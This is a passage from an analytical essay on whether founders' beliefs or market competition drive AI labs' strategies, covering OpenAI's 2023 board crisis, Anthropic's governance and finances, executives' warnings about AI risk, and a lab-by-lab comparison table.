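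Anthropic has a trust designed to overrule the founders and investors if necessary. The trust's five members have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors, according to the Future of Life Institute. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the arrangement, and the majority required rises as the trust gains power. Outsiders can't know how independent the trust will be until it opposes something that both the managers and the shareholders want.

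On 17 November 2023, Sutskever and three other directors of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI removed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, who resigned the same day.

OpenAI's board had the legal power to remove Altman. Its duty was to the company's mission, and one director, Helen Toner, reportedly told executives that even destroying the company could be consistent with that mission. But Microsoft, which had promised OpenAI billions of dollars, offered to hire Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave. Employees were also waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. By the following Wednesday Altman was back, and all but one of the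 directors who had removed him had agreed to step down.

There is little evidence that the five-day crisis at OpenAI was a fight between safety and profit, though people often describe it that way. A law firm's review for the new board found that the old board fired Sam Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The crisis showed that a non-profit with the voting power still controls very little if its staff and its main supplier of computing power can leave together.

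OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the business and Microsoft about 27%. The foundation can still appoint and remove the company's directors. But OpenAI removed its cap on investors' profits, which would have sent any excess to the non-profit. Shareholders therefore have much more to lose if the foundation tells the company to stop.

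The founders have also grown richer. In May 2026, Brockman testified that his stake might be worth more than $20 billion, and perhaps nearly $30 billion, according to Axios. He also acknowledged that he had agreed with OpenAI's original promise to work free from the need for financial returns.

### The bills to come

Anthropic's securities filing of 2 November 2026 shows the pressure on a frontier lab. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that the company's quarterly revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing power. Most of its $23.3 billion net loss was an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares.

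Anthropic had committed to spend roughly $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate of sales. Revenue had grown 47% since the previous quarter. If it kept growing that fast each quarter for another year, the same commitments would equal less than three years of revenue. A company with such obligations can withstand a six-week delay, but a halt of several years would be much harder to withstand.

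Some of this pressure comes from the founders' own beliefs. They thought that more computing power would produce much better AI, so they signed contracts that make sense only if that belief is right and customers keep paying. Those contracts now push the company to grow even if the founders later want to slow down. OpenAI has made large commitments for the same reason, but its June filing for a stock-market listing was confidential. Meta can fund more of its spending from advertising, and Liang funded DeepSeek's early work with trading profits, so both could disappoint outside investors with less risk.

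### Is the talk of danger marketing?

In a popular version of the market explanation, AI executives warn of catastrophe to make their products sound powerful. If warnings sell AI, the companies that profit most from AI should issue them.

Leaders of the big technology companies that profit from AI have mostly not shared the lab founders' fears about it. In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Microsoft's chief technology officer signed too, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told WIRED the next month that he was "not at all worried" about AGI. Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fears of an AI takeover were more hysterical than valid, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped in 2018. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which has probably gained more from AI than any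 other company, compared AI to a microwave oven in 2023. More recently he said that chief executives who make apocalyptic warnings have "a god complex", according to Axios.

So big technology companies do not generally give these warnings. Companies that sell only AI could still be giving them because they need investors to think AI will change everything. But people who expect AI to be extremely powerful are the most likely to start an AI company, so this pattern would appear whether or not the warnings were sincere.

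Three founders warned about AI before they had an AI product to sell. Shane Legg named it as his top risk in 2011, Musk compared it to nuclear weapons in 2014 and Altman wrote about extinction in February 2015. That June, while planning OpenAI, Altman said AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". The joke suggests that he already saw AI as both a danger and a business opportunity.

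Altman's warnings became milder as OpenAI's sales grew. In November 2023, shortly before the board removed him, he said he didn't think everyone would go extinct. An essay he published in September 2024 didn't mention extinction and named only one specific drawback, disruption to jobs. If fear were good for sales, a marketing-minded executive with a hit product would have talked about the danger more. By then, Altman apparently thought such talk put people off.

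Others suspect that the labs exaggerate the danger to get regulations that small competitors can't afford. The labs had a chance to support a safety law in 2024, when California considered SB 1047. The bill would have imposed safety duties mainly on developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. The companies may have preferred a weaker federal law, and Amodei's later proposals would burden some of Anthropic's rivals. But Google and OpenAI, which both had leaders who had signed the statement on extinction, worked against a rule that would have spared most small firms.

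Selling to businesses gives a lab reason to advertise safety, as the market explanation predicts, but it doesn't explain lab leaders' warnings about human extinction. Customers such as banks worry mainly about leaks and wrong answers. Mistral and Cohere sell to the same kind of customer by promising control over data, and their leaders rarely talk about extinction.

The accusation of marketing through fear, which Mensch made about the publicity around Mythos, is more plausible when a company announces that a new model is alarmingly capable, because the announcement advertises the model whatever its author intends. But the executive's sincerity hardly matters here, because outsiders can test the model. Mythos did turn out to be able to run whole attacks by itself.

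### The four checks, lab by lab

The table shows how each lab does on the four checks.

| Lab | Belief stated before it paid | Sacrifice | Compared with similar rivals | What came before the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman's fear of AI, yes; gradual release, no | Small until 2026, when it dropped a flagship model | Opened a chatbot to everyone before Google or Anthropic did | Need for money, a rumour about a rival, then security failures |
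| Anthropic | Yes, from 2016 | Held Claude back in 2022; refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026 | Rivals accepted those terms | Stronger competitors, before both Claude's launch and the weaker promise to pause |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, from 2010 | Took a lower offer for the company; gave away protein structures | More science than its rivals, but similar chatbots | ChatGPT |
| Meta | LeCun, yes; Zuckerberg, unclear | Little while it sold no access to models | More open than Google in 2023 and 2024 | Disappointing models, then Chinese competition |
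| Mistral | Partly, from 2021 | Refused to sell the company | Aleph Alpha stopped competing at the frontier | Better free models from China |
| xAI | Fear of AI, yes, from 2014 | Little | Less cautious than its rivals, despite that fear | A spare data centre and a rival that needed one |
| DeepSeek | Yes, from 2023 | Published methods that competitors used | Moonshot kept its models closed until 2025 | Openness has not changed, though prices have |
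| Moonshot | No; Yang defended closed models in 2024 | Little | Followed DeepSeek | DeepSeek's success |

The test in the first column is the easiest to pass, and most of the labs pass it at least partly. But an early belief doesn't always predict what a lab will do, as Musk's fear of AI shows. The last column mostly supports the market explanation, but that is partly because market events have dates, while founders rarely announce when they began to have doubts.

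### Beliefs first, competition later

Founders' beliefs may determine who starts a lab and what it does in its early years, because it has few customers to satisfy at that stage. Market competition may then determine which of those choices last.

The argument that beliefs led founders to start AI labs is convincing for the early labs. In 2010, a business plan about solving intelligence confused most investors, and someone who mainly wanted to get rich had easier options. By 2023, ChatGPT had shown that AI could make money, so starting a lab was weaker evidence of unusual beliefs.

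There is also good evidence that competition eliminates some strategies. Mustafa Suleyman left Google in 2022 and co-founded Inflection, a public benefit corporation that made Pi, a chatbot designed to be kind. Inflection raised $1.3 billion in 2023. Pi had loyal users, but the company had no clear way to pay for ever-larger models. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of the staff, and what remained of Inflection turned to business customers. Such cases bias any comparison of today's leading labs, because it leaves out founders whose beliefs led to commercial failure.

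But competition did not push every lab towards the same strategy. DeepSeek kept publishing its models after taking billions from outside investors. Anthropic refused the Pentagon five years after its founding in 2021, by which time it had far more to lose. Neither decision fits a simple account in which founders' beliefs shape a lab's early strategy and competition shapes it later.

Liang and Anthropic could both absorb a loss. Liang had his own fortune and controlled the votes, and Anthropic had fast-growing sales to other customers. Success can therefore restore some of the freedom that competition takes from a founder. This would also explain why Anthropic could delay a model in November 2026, just after it had taken the lead. Mallaby leans towards thinking that the race among the labs was inevitable. The LessWrong *Book review* disagrees and points out that hostile countries have cooperated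 on nuclear weapons. If a leader with money to spare can choose to slow down, the reviewer is probably right that at least some of the race was a choice.
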